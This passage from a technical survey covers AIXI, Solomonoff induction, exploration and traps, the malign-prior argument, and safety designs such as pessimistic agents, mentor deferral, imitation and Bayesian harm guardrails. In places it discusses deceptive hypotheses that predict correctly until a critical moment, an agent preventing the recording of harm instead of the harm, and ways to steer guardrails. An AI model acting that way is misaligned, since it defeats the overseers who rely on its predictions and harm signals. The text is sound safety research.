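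With ε = 0.1, ν has a weight of about 0.909, and the agent values a deviation from π at no more than 0.091. Suppose that π is really worth 0.11 and that another policy would bring a reward of 1 at every step. As the agent learns, its estimate for π settles close to 0.11. Because this exceeds 0.091, the agent keeps following π. Learning π's value accurately therefore keeps the agent from trying the better policy. A single positive reward after a deviation would reduce ν's weight to zero, but the agent never deviates.

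The agent abandons π only if it expects almost no reward from following it. A smaller ε lowers that threshold and requires very few additional bits. The last column below gives Leike and Hutter's bound on the number of extra bits that the dogmatic machine needs to run the reference machine's programs.

| ε | Posterior weight of ν | Most that a deviation can seem worth | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
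| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.00100 | 10 |

In the other direction, the reference machine needs a description of π and ε, which is short if both are simple. So requiring short interpreters in both directions would not exclude these priors either. No test of prediction would exclude them, because as long as the agent follows π, ξ′ is a constant multiple of ξ and the two give identical probabilities for every percept.

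Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy π, some universal prior makes AIXI's value at the start almost equal to π's in every environment, computable or not. With γ = 0.9, rewards after the first 44 steps contribute less than 0.01, so it is enough to control those 44. Only finitely many histories are that short. After each one, π has a positive value in ξ, because ξ contains an environment that gives reward 1 forever. So ε can be set below the smallest of these values, which makes AIXI copy π for 44 steps.

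### The indifference prior

A second construction applies to an agent with a finite lifetime, which cares only about its first m rewards. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The machine uses m random bits as a key, as in the earlier prediction example, but here it uses the key to reverse the agent's actions before passing them to an ordinary universal machine.

Whatever the agent does, the ordinary machine then receives a random sequence of actions. The first m percepts have the same probabilities under every policy, so all policies have the same value and are optimal. AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Learning one bit of the key doesn't help, because the next bit is independent of it.

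This prior is easier to dismiss than the dogmatic one because its machine needs m extra bits to simulate the ordinary one and has to be built for a specific agent lifetime. If the lifetime grows while the machine stays the same, the result no longer holds.

### Why AIXI has no invariance theorem

Changing the universal machine adds a bounded number of prediction errors, but a four-bit change can make AIXI lose most of the available reward at every step, forever. Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem for AIXI is possible.

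The contrast is sharpest when the agent's task is prediction itself. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit and 0 otherwise, and the policy π predicts every third bit correctly. With a prior that is dogmatic about π, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, fewer than an agent that guesses at random. Its mixture may predict the sequence very well, but AIXI won't act on those predictions because it expects to lose all future reward if it departs from π.

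The problem comes from planning ahead with beliefs that the agent never tests, and it disappears if the agent cares only about the next reward. Such an agent assigns π a value close to 0 whenever it expects π's next guess to be wrong, so the threat gives it no reason to follow π. Leike and Hutter cite a theorem of Hutter's that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction when its horizon is this short.

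The same dependence affects a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined a policy's intelligence as its initial value in ξ, an average over all computable environments with more weight on simple ones. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, provided the measure and AIXI use the same prior. If they use different ones, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. For example, if the measure's prior gives weight 1 − ε to an environment where the reward is always 0 after AIXI's first action and always 1 after any other first action, AIXI scores at most ε, and any policy with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε. For some universal priors, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

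### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved that AIXI, like prediction with ξ, is Pareto optimal, a guarantee that doesn't depend on the prior. But Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, so the guarantee doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

If a policy π were not Pareto optimal, some policy σ would do at least as well in every environment and better in one. The two policies would then act differently after some history that both can reach, while some reward is still available. Consider an environment that replays the percepts of this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is π's and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment π does strictly better than σ, which contradicts the assumption.

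This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action. The class of all computable environments contains one like it for every such pair of policies, so no policy can beat another across the whole class. Pareto optimality therefore gives no reason to prefer AIXI to an agent that repeats the same action forever.

### Asymptotic optimality

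Another standard asks only that the agent eventually do well. A policy π is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment μ of the class,

V*_μ(h) − V_μ(π|h) → 0

with probability 1 along the histories that π itself produces. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time tends to 0, so that the agent may make costly trials as long as they become rare.

The two-lever example shows why the strong version is so hard to satisfy. In environment A, left always gives a reward of 1/2 and right always gives 0. Environment B(T) is the same until step T, and from then on right gives 1. All of these environments are computable. The argument starts with any policy that makes no random choices, acting in A.

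- If it pulls right infinitely often, each pull costs it a reward of 1/2, so the gap returns to at least (1 − γ)/2 infinitely often.
- If it pulls right only finitely often, choose T after its last pull. In B(T) it sees exactly what it would see in A, keeps pulling left, and falls short by 1/2 at every later step.

Either way, it isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. Kim and Lee cite a stronger theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that, for any ε below 1/4, no deterministic policy eventually keeps the gap below ε in every environment.

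Weak asymptotic optimality is achievable, but AIXI lacks even that. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal over all computable environments. The levers again show how this can happen. Let an agent's mixture contain only A and the environments B(T), and let δ be the total posterior probability of those B(T) that it has not yet ruled out. If it pulls right now, it gets at most γ/2 in A and at most 1 in the others. If it never pulls right again, it gets at least 1/2. So it stops trying right for good once

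δ < (1 − γ)/(2 − γ)

or 1/11 for γ = 0.9. In A, each failed trial rules out every earlier T, so repeated trials would bring δ below this limit. The agent therefore makes finitely many trials and then stops, and in some B(T) it stops too soon.

The prior is not dogmatic and may be quite sensible. The agent balances exploring and collecting reward optimally, as judged by its own beliefs. So finding a natural universal machine would not be enough, though a good one might keep the losses small in environments people care about.

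A more patient agent tries for longer, since the limit is about 0.0099 for γ = 0.99 and tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. This fits a positive result that Leike and Hutter report from Hutter's earlier work on ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next percept depends only on the last percept and action, and the agent can always return to any state. A Bayes-optimal policy over this class is strongly asymptotically optimal if the agent looks further ahead as time passes.

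### Agents that explore

The remedy is to make the agent try actions that it would otherwise avoid because of its beliefs. Lattimore's BayesExp follows AIXI's policy but adds periods in which it acts to gain information. Leike and Hutter report that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal for every choice of universal machine.

An agent that uses *Thompson sampling* draws an environment at random from its posterior distribution, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. If it gives "right pays 1" a probability of 0.05, it will take about 20 draws on average to try right, whereas AIXI would never try it. The posterior probability of an untested hypothesis doesn't fall while the agent does other things, so the agent almost surely tests it eventually. Once trials have refuted a hypothesis, the agent stops drawing it, so trials become rarer and rarer in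 environment A.

Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in expectation, even in environments with randomness, and the result holds under the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.1, about one draw in eleven is an environment from ξ instead of ν, and the policy for that environment will usually depart from π sooner or later. If ν is false, the first positive reward after that departure refutes it. If ν is true, the agent has lost all future reward, but it still counts as asymptotically optimal because every policy is equally good from then on. Leike guarantees something about total reward only by assuming that the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes. In that case the agent's *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step tends to 0.

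### Exploring without a model of the environment

Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, uses the history to predict its own discounted reward over the next H steps for each possible action. It does this without a model of the environment, by averaging over many predictors as Solomonoff induction does. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a fixed probability τ it picks an action at random.

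The agent knows the total reward of the H steps only after they are over, so it can't add the total to its data at once. Kim and Lee solve this with N separate predictors, where N is at least H. Each predictor receives a past total only at every Nth step, by which time all the rewards in it have arrived.

AIQI is provably strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that with probability 1 the gap between it and the best policy eventually stays below any number greater than ε. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, AIQI achieves this if it explores at one step in a thousand, looks 66 steps ahead, rounds the totals to a thousandth, and uses 104 predictors. The negative theorem does not apply because AIQI makes random choices.

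Random exploration extends the accuracy of the agent's predictions from its own policy to others. Every action has a probability of at least τ/|A| at every step, where |A| is the number of actions, so any finite plan of k steps has a probability of at least (τ/|A|)^k. The error in predicting what follows the plan is therefore at most about (|A|/τ)^k times the on-policy error. Since the on-policy error tends to 0, so does the error for the plan.

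The factor is enormous, though. With two actions and the settings above, the proof covers plans of up to 39 steps and requires the total variation distance to fall below about 10^(−129). Kim and Lee give no bound on how long this takes. AIQI may do much better in practice, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee about its performance at any particular time.

The proof also requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that the class of predictors must contain the true distribution of AIQI's own future rewards. This is hard to arrange because those rewards depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on its predictions, which depend on the class. Adding the missing predictor changes the agent's behaviour, and then another predictor may be missing.

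A known solution uses a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about the probable output of programs that may call the same oracle. When any fixed answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. Some reflective oracles are limit computable. With such an oracle, Kim and Lee can choose a class that contains the required predictor, as long as programs with the oracle can also estimate the true environment.

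AIXI keeps one advantage over AIQI. Suppose another policy chose all the actions in the history, and this history contains enough information for some policy to approach optimal value in every environment of the class. Hutter proved that AIXI then does so too, since it can learn about the environment from the data regardless of which policy chose the actions. Kim and Lee show that AIQI can fail here. It learns from such data how much reward followed each action when the other policy made the later choices, and this may be a poor guide to the action's value when AIQI makes those choices itself.

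### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct alternative, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's mixture to the single sequence of alternating actions and percepts, and evaluates an action by conditioning on it, as if it had observed that action.

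An action that the agent does not take is now an off-sequence history in the earlier sense, and conditioning on it can reverse what the agent believes. Suppose that after a long run of left pulls, two hypotheses about agent and world together remain. Under the first, which has probability 99%, the agent pulls right next with probability 1/10,000, and right pays 1. Under the second, which has probability 1%, the agent is certain to pull right next, and right pays 0. Conditioning on a right pull multiplies the first hypothesis's probability by 1/10,000 and the second's by 1. After renormalizing, the probability that right pays 1 is about 1%. AIXI would put that probability at 99%, because it updates only on percepts.

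An agent can keep pulling left without learning what reward a right pull would give. If the rewards are predictable, the earlier argument about the first 0 after a run of 1s also applies to the first right pull.

Joint AIXI can also have trouble predicting rewards for actions that do occur. Wyeth and Hutter consider a very simple environment in which the actions are 0 and 1 and the reward equals the action. Using the result of Lattimore and colleagues on repeated bits, they show that for some sequences of actions, the probability that the joint mixture gives to all the correct rewards so far tends to 0. Under AIXI's mixture, this probability stays above a fixed positive number for every sequence of actions, so the joint mixture does not dominate AIXI's.

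This failure is a worst case. The sequences that cause it are incomputable, and an agent that learned to choose 1 every time would produce a sequence that the joint mixture predicts well. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether joint AIXI's own choices ever cause the failure. They show that normalisation removes the failure in all deterministic environments, as it does for the repeated bits, but it is an open question whether it does so in environments with randomness. They also describe a variant that keeps the joint hypotheses but updates their weights only on percepts. Its mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and the joint mixture.

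### Correct predictions and arbitrary behaviour

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops joint prediction for interacting agents. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, which specifies how both the agent and everything else behave. If the agent's mixture ρ dominates the true universe, its predictions of both percepts and its own actions merge strongly with the truth. Solomonoff's mixture can't guarantee this, because the agent's policy is harder to compute than any hypothesis in the mixture. The paper therefore uses reflective oracles, and a related device it introduces, to build a hypothesis class that contains the agent.

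The agent must also be able to evaluate actions it doesn't take, so the paper requires ρ to give every finite history a positive probability, a condition it calls a "grain of uncertainty". This ensures that the agent has a belief about every action, but not that the belief is correct.

One of the paper's examples shows how much then depends on the prior. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent starts with probability α that the other is an exact copy of itself and probability 1 − α that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Let m_k be the prior probability that a policy defects in each of the first k rounds if its opponent does too.

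After k rounds in which both defected, the odds that the other is a copy are

α m_k : (1 − α) m_k² = α : (1 − α) m_k

If the other agent is a copy, cooperating yields a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If it is independent, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1, whatever the other does. The agent therefore cooperates once it considers a copy more likely, which happens when m_k falls below α/(1 − α). For α = 0.1 this threshold is 1/9. If m_k tends to 0.05, both agents eventually start to cooperate and never stop. If it tends to 0.2, they defect forever. In both cases their predictions of what happens converge to the truth, but the cases differ in what the agents believe about an action that neither has tried.

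The paper's general result applies to any environment with several agents and any deterministic policy for each agent. For each agent, there are beliefs under which its policy is the best response and every prediction about what actually happens is exactly right. This holds both for agents that predict their own actions and for agents that do not, such as AIXI.

An important exception goes back to Kalai and Lehrer. In a repeated game, suppose that each agent knows its own payoffs, sees every move the others make, and treats their choices as independent of its own. If all the agents respond optimally to beliefs that play never contradicts, they behave as they would in some Nash equilibrium, where each policy is a best response to what the others do. They may still be wrong about how the others would react to a move that nobody makes, but they can't believe that a deviation would bring a reward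 of 0 forever if their own payoffs rule that out. The dogmatic prior depends on the agent having to learn its rewards from experience.

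## Why small prediction error does not secure safe behaviour

The convergence theorems suggest an argument that an agent built on the universal mixture would be safe:

1. The total expected error of its predictions is finite.
2. Large errors therefore become rare.
3. Rare errors do little harm.
4. So an agent that acts on these predictions is safe.

The total prediction error is finite if the environment is computable, but only for predictions about the results of actions the agent takes. Its beliefs about other actions can stay wrong forever, as happens with the dogmatic prior. Large errors about the actions it takes become rare, although the theorem doesn't determine when the last one occurs. This doesn't mean that rare errors do little harm, because the theorems about loss assume a limit on how much harm one error can do.

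### What one error can cost

Hutter's bound on extra loss requires every loss to lie between 0 and 1. If the largest possible loss at one step is B, we can divide all losses by B, apply the theorem and scale back up. This gives

√L(ξ) − √L(μ) ≤ √(2 B K(μ) ln 2)

For a source of 1,000 bits, someone who relies on ξ could lose up to 1,386 B even if someone who knew μ would lose nothing. If B is $10 million, that is about $13.9 billion. If there is no largest loss, the theorem gives no limit.

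Suppose someone uses ξ to predict each day whether a river will flood the next day, and a 1,000-bit program determines when the floods come. By the halving argument, ξ makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses. Suppose it makes all 1,000, of which 999 are false alarms that cost $1,000 each and one is a missed flood that costs $10 million. The missed flood costs about ten times as much as all the false alarms together, but it counts as only one error toward the bound.

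High stakes also require more accuracy than the bound guarantees. Suppose an action gains 1 unit each time but has a 1/1,000 chance of causing a disaster that loses 10,000 units. The action is worthwhile only if the probability of disaster is below about 1/10,000, but an agent that puts it at one in a million will choose the action anyway. The divergence between the two predictions is only about 0.0059 per step, so a total of 693 allows about 117,000 such steps, with about 117 expected disasters. Each disaster multiplies the odds in favour of the true source by 1,000, or about ten bits. A source that starts 1,000 bits behind therefore needs roughly a hundred disasters to catch up, which cannot happen if the first one destroys the agent.

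Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) object to bounded losses for a related reason in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. People tolerate events with a probability of one in ten, but they keep the probability of most devastating events well below 1%. So an increase in an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% should worry us much more than an increase from 1% to 2%. A bounded loss can't reflect this, because it limits how bad an outcome can be, however carefully people avoid it.

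### Traps

A *trap* is an action whose bad consequences nobody can undo. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates traps with two environments. In one, choosing action a at the first step leads to the best possible outcome at every later step, and choosing b leads to the worst. In the other, a and b swap roles.

If the best outcome has reward 1 and the worst has reward 0, a policy that chooses *a* with probability q has value q in one environment and 1 − q in the other. The best policy for each environment has value 1, so every policy's expected loss is at least half of the available reward in at least one of them. More computing power or patience doesn't help, because the agent has to make the decisive choice before it has any evidence.

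But the environments are easy to predict. An agent that gives each a weight of 1/2 assigns probability 1/2 to a reward of 1 at the first step. After that step, it knows which environment it is in and predicts everything correctly, including its lack of reward if it chose badly. Its squared error over all time is 1/4 and its total log loss is 1 bit.

The difficulty does not arise in environments where no short series of mistakes does much harm, such as slot machines with fixed odds or finite systems in which the agent can get from any state to any other. But Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments. Asymptotic optimality remains possible only because an agent already caught in a trap counts as optimal.

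### Why thorough exploration is dangerous

An agent that stops exploring may miss a much better policy, as AIXI can. Agents that avoid this problem have to keep exploring, and *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that this eventually destroys or incapacitates them in dangerous environments.

The proof assumes that the true environment is computable and never offers nearly maximal reward forever. Take any action available in a recurring situation that an algorithm can recognise. Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal agent takes this action there only n times. Now consider an environment identical to the true one until the agent takes the action there for the (n + 1)th time, after which it gives a reward of 1 forever.

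This environment is also computable. Since the agent never takes the action again, its experience is the same in both environments. But in the second one, it could get a value of 1 every time the situation recurs, and its actual value stays below 1 by a fixed amount. The agent is therefore not strongly asymptotically optimal, which contradicts the assumption, so it must take the action infinitely often. By induction, it must also carry out every finite computable plan infinitely often, as long as the situation where the plan starts keeps recurring.

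Now suppose there is always such a plan with at least a 1/1,000 probability of destroying the agent. After 10,000 attempts, the agent's chance of survival is at most about 1 in 22,000, and it tends to 0 with further attempts. So, with probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or eventually loses the ability to do so. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer find a way to destroy itself.

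The theorem holds for any event, not just destruction. The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Either the event happens, or opportunities for it become so rare that their share of all steps does not stay above any positive number. The result holds for Thompson sampling and BayesExp even in environments that offer maximal reward forever. Kim and Lee's AIQI also tries every finite plan again and again, because it never stops taking random actions.

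Cohen, Catt and Hutter report that one of them wondered as a child whether jumping from a great height would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but he could not rule out that he was missing an enormous benefit. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, so they regard AIXI's tendency to stop exploring as reasonable.

They also propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choices. In the limit, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to 0. The mentor must be trustworthy enough not to do anything disastrous, but doesn't have to be an expert.

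Having the mentor veto dangerous actions would be less reliable in complicated environments. A person might fail to recognise the danger in a long, unfamiliar series of actions proposed by an agent, even if they would never carry it out themselves.

### Hypotheses that contain reasoners

The harm discussed so far comes from ordinary mistakes. In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior's predictions might also contain errors that someone chose in order to cause harm. Xu (2020) develops this argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, using the example of predicting what a person will type next.

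One program that predicts what a person types simulates the person and their surroundings. Another simulates the universe from its beginning and then picks out the typing. The second takes vastly longer to run but may be shorter, because the early universe may be easier to describe than a person. The universal prior weights programs by length, regardless of running time, so the second program may receive more weight.

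A third kind of program simulates a different universe, in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings work out that some predictors elsewhere use the universal prior. They also work out where in their own universe a short program would be likely to read its output from. They simulate our universe and write the correct predictions in those places, so the program that reads them keeps its weight as a hypothesis about our data. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, the beings instead write whatever would lead to the decision they want.

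Such a program might be short. Programmers have written Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid of cells whose rules produce very complex patterns, in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a universe with intelligent life and a rule for reading its output. By comparison, Xu estimates that the observations available to anyone using the prior for an important decision would contain at least a million bytes.

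The program still has to compete with the ordinary explanation of the data, which must specify where in our universe the observations come from. The beings can save bits by concentrating on the predictors they want to influence. Xu guesses that they might care about one decision in a thousand, and about only one universal machine in a million to a billion, those on which their own universe has a short description. Together, this would give them an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits.

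One objection is that a program that predicts correctly for a while and then deceives must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. Xu replies that the deception doesn't have to be part of the program. The program specifies only a universe and a place to read from, and the beings who evolve there decide to deceive.

Other objections concern the beings' power to carry out the plan:

- The simplest places to read from may be beyond their control, such as a cell that the program reads from the first moment, before any life exists. Xu answers that the ordinary explanation also has to specify when its data begin, so it pays a similar price.
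- Simulating other universes may cost the beings more than the influence is worth. Xu considers this an open question, since some universes may have far more computing power than others.
- Beings in different universes may want opposite things and cancel each other out. Xu replies that the simplest such universe may outweigh the rest, or that the beings may take turns, with each of a hundred groups intervening in 1% of cases.

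None of these replies shows that the deceptive programs outweigh the ordinary ones. Whether they do depends on the relative lengths of programs that nobody can write down, and the answer may differ from one reference machine to another.

### A change of mind

Cole Wyeth, who co-authored the work on joint AIXI, used to reject Christiano's malign prior argument. He reasoned that if the universal prior gives a high probability to our being in someone's simulation, then perhaps we should too, in which case nothing has gone wrong. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) describes what made this reply less convincing to him.

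Solomonoff induction does not assume that the predictor runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Before any data arrives, it does not favour observations from a robot's camera over observations from the inside of a star. A hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify that the observations come from an intelligent agent's surroundings. A hypothesis that includes the beings in the other universe needs fewer of these bits, because they would only simulate places where someone makes decisions. We already know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, so this advantage is spurious for us.

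A review published under Xu's post likewise attributes the problem to hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own observations, and argues that any powerful reasoner that uses such hypotheses and prefers simpler ones would face it. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, also holds that the argument does not depend on Solomonoff induction. If they are right, replacing the universal prior with a computable prior would not be enough to remove the threat.

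Wyeth still doubts that the argument works in practice. The other universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a very late time may take many bits. Its inhabitants must have enormous computing power and care about influencing universes they can never visit, and they may also need to coordinate with others like them. The predictor in our universe must also be able to reason about them, although it can't simulate them in detail.

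The deceptive hypothesis must also specify when the intervention happens. Moments with short descriptions become rarer as time passes, so the predictor should eventually learn that it is not in such a simulation. But this may take many years, and important moments may be among the easiest to describe. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

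### What the error bound rules out

The bound holds whether or not a hypothesis contains reasoners. Suppose the true source has a weight of 2^(−1000), and a deceptive hypothesis that has made the same predictions so far has a weight of 2^(−990). The odds stay at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the deceptive hypothesis. If it then gives probability 1 to the wrong symbol, their weighted mixture gives the right symbol a probability of 1/1,025. This error adds about 10 bits of log loss and eliminates the deceptive hypothesis.

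An error bound of 1,000 bits allows a hundred such episodes in a row. So the bound rules out endless deception, but a single deception may be enough to cause harm. Unlike the postponed errors, these errors would not require a specially designed reference machine, and their timing would depend on the decision at stake.

Readers of Wyeth's post disagreed about how reassuring the bound is. One argued that a version of Solomonoff induction with limits on program length and running time would behave sanely because it has the same kind of error bound. Another replied that a deceptive hypothesis can stay well within the bound by predicting accurately until a critical moment, or by making false predictions only about actions that the agent is unlikely to take.

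False predictions about untried actions are especially hard to correct. If a hypothesis falsely predicts a reward for some action, the agent can take the action and discover the error, but if it falsely predicts a disaster, the agent may avoid the action forever and never find out. The dogmatic prior controls AIXI's behaviour through this kind of avoidance.

For a computable source or environment, and leaving aside cases of probability 0, the limits are as follows.

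| What the bound excludes | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Infinitely many errors above any fixed size | One such error at the most expensive step |
| More than K(μ) wrong guesses about a source with no randomness | One wrong guess that causes nearly all the harm |
| Endless large errors about what follows the agent's own actions | Permanent errors about actions it never takes |

### Accurate predictions and the wrong goal

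An agent could predict everything correctly, including the results of actions it does not take, and still do harm. It can learn from its predictions what each action would lead to, but not which results are desirable. AIXI, for example, maximises the reward signal it receives. If it could increase that signal by interfering with the device that sends it, better predictions would help it do so.

Learning from more data may not correct the goal either. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares two hypotheses about a signal that is supposed to report harm. One is that the signal shows whether harm has occurred, and the other is that it shows whether harm has been recorded. As long as the recording works, the two hypotheses make the same predictions, so more data does not change the ratio of their weights.

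If the recording fails, the evidence favours the wrong target. Suppose real harm occurs but the signal shows none. If the hypothesis about real harm gave this a probability of 1% and the hypothesis about recorded harm gave it 99%, the odds shift by a factor of 99 towards the hypothesis about recorded harm. That hypothesis predicts the signal better, but an agent that tries to avoid recorded harm has a reason to prevent the recording instead of the harm.

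### Keeping the truth among the plausible hypotheses

Several designs also use the same mathematics to make an agent more cautious, by replacing the average over hypotheses with the worst case among the plausible ones. They rely on the fact that the true hypothesis rarely becomes implausible.

The posterior weight of the true distribution μ is its prior weight w(μ) divided by the capital of a gambler who bets according to ξ at μ's odds. Since that capital cannot grow on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of μ never falls below δ w(μ). If μ starts with a weight of 1/1,000, there is at least a 99% chance that its weight never falls below 1/100,000. In that case, an agent that considers every hypothesis above that weight will always consider μ.

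### Pessimism and precedent

Cohen and Hutter's agent ranks environments by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments. Suppose a risky policy has a value of 0.95 in an environment with weight 0.99 and a value of 0 in one with weight 0.01, while a cautious policy has a value of 0.6 in both. The risky policy is much better on average, but with β = 0.995 the agent keeps both environments and chooses the cautious policy.

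The agent also has a mentor. At each step it samples an environment and a model of the mentor from its posterior distributions. It lets the mentor act if the value of following that model in that environment exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers to the mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring tends to 0.

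Their main safety result concerns any event E that has not happened before. Let μ_E be an environment that is identical to the true one until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever after. This is the same kind of threat that the dogmatic prior makes, but here it protects against unprecedented actions. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so μ_E keeps a fixed share of μ's weight. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E therefore probably stays among the environments that the agent considers. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent avoids it or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent itself is ever the first to cause E is at most

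(1 − β)/w(μ_E)

The designers do not have to describe E or even foresee it. But the true environment and μ_E must both be in the agent's class, so E must be simple enough to detect within the class's computational limits. True rewards must also stay above some positive minimum, and the designers must trust the mentor not to cause a catastrophe.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If μ has 1,000 bits and E adds 20, reducing the probability to 1% requires 1 − β to be below 2^(−1020)/100. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that μ gains weight. If μ's weight reaches 10%, β can leave out about one part in a billion of the posterior. The agent still can't be run for any rich class of environments. By the same theorem, it also tends to avoid beneficial events that have never happened before.

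It also does not make the agent behave like its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails with a fair coin, although the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. Whatever the value of β, the agent's choices favour heads in the long run. An observer will therefore almost surely become 99% certain that the coin is biased, which would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice. For β close to 1, the safety theorem implies that the mentor probably makes the toss that brings the observer to 99% certainty. So the agent can bring about a situation in which an ordinary action by the mentor completes the event.

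### Imitation that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda have the agent imitate a demonstrator instead of using rewards. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. For example, if one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives both 0.5, the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5, takes the second with probability 0.3, and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.2.

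A model is plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all more probable models. If the true model starts with weight w, it always stays in the plausible set with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. The probability of asking for help tends to 0, because the sum of its cubes over all time has an expected value of at most

|A| α^(−3) (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of actions. As long as the true model stays in the set, the imitator's probabilities also converge to the demonstrator's.

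In a simulation, the imitator chose restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models. Each of the 20 runs lasted 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which required a recommendation. The imitator asked for help 487 times per run on average, and no client left in any run.

The theoretical guarantees are much weaker. With two actions, w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, the formula gives about 4.8 × 10^19. That would allow about 5 × 10^22 steps at which the probability of asking exceeds 0.1.

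Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that events that are sufficiently unlikely when the demonstrator acts remain unlikely when the imitator does. This result holds however bad the events are, so it addresses the weakness of bounded losses. But the upper bound on an event's probability under the imitator falls extremely slowly as its probability under the demonstrator falls. With the same settings and 1,000 steps, the bound is below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about 10 to the power of −158 million.

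The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be in the class, α to be well below an unknown weight, and the environment to respond the same way whoever chooses the action. There is no reason to expect such an imitator to do better than its demonstrator, and it is only as safe as the demonstrator.

### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues separate the safety check from the agent. Before the agent takes an action, a *guardrail* estimates the probability of harm and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. The estimate is the highest probability of harm under any plausible hypothesis, rather than an average over hypotheses. Plausibility is defined as it is for the imitator. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never lower than the true probability of harm, at any step or for any action.

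This also limits what a deceptive hypothesis can do. As long as the true hypothesis is in the plausible set, no other hypothesis can bring the highest estimate of harm below the true probability. A deceptive hypothesis can therefore block safe actions but can't get a dangerous one approved. It might still steer the agent by predicting harm from every action except one.

A small α also helps when one hypothesis predicts actual harm and another predicts recorded harm, because both then probably stay plausible until the recording first fails. If the hypothesis about actual harm counts tampering with the recording as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

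A small α makes guardrails excessively cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on an agent that chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, with 1,024 possible vectors determining the rewards. A reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion, so the pursuit of reward conflicted with safety. In this setup, α must be below about 0.00005 to guarantee correct estimates with 95% probability. But when α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm from dangerous actions, and explosions were frequent.

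Even if a guardrail limits the risk of each action, the risk can still accumulate over the agent's lifetime. A guardrail that knew the true probabilities still allowed many explosions when it accepted every risk up to 10%. If each of 25 actions carries a 10% risk, the probability of at least one explosion is 93%.

With a universal prior, the guardrail would be far more cautious. If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to describe, α must be below δ · 2^(−1000). For any action the agent has never tried, some hypothesis agrees with the truth about everything observed so far but predicts that the action will cause harm. If that hypothesis needs only 30 more bits than the true one, a small enough α will keep it in the plausible set, and the guardrail will reject the action.

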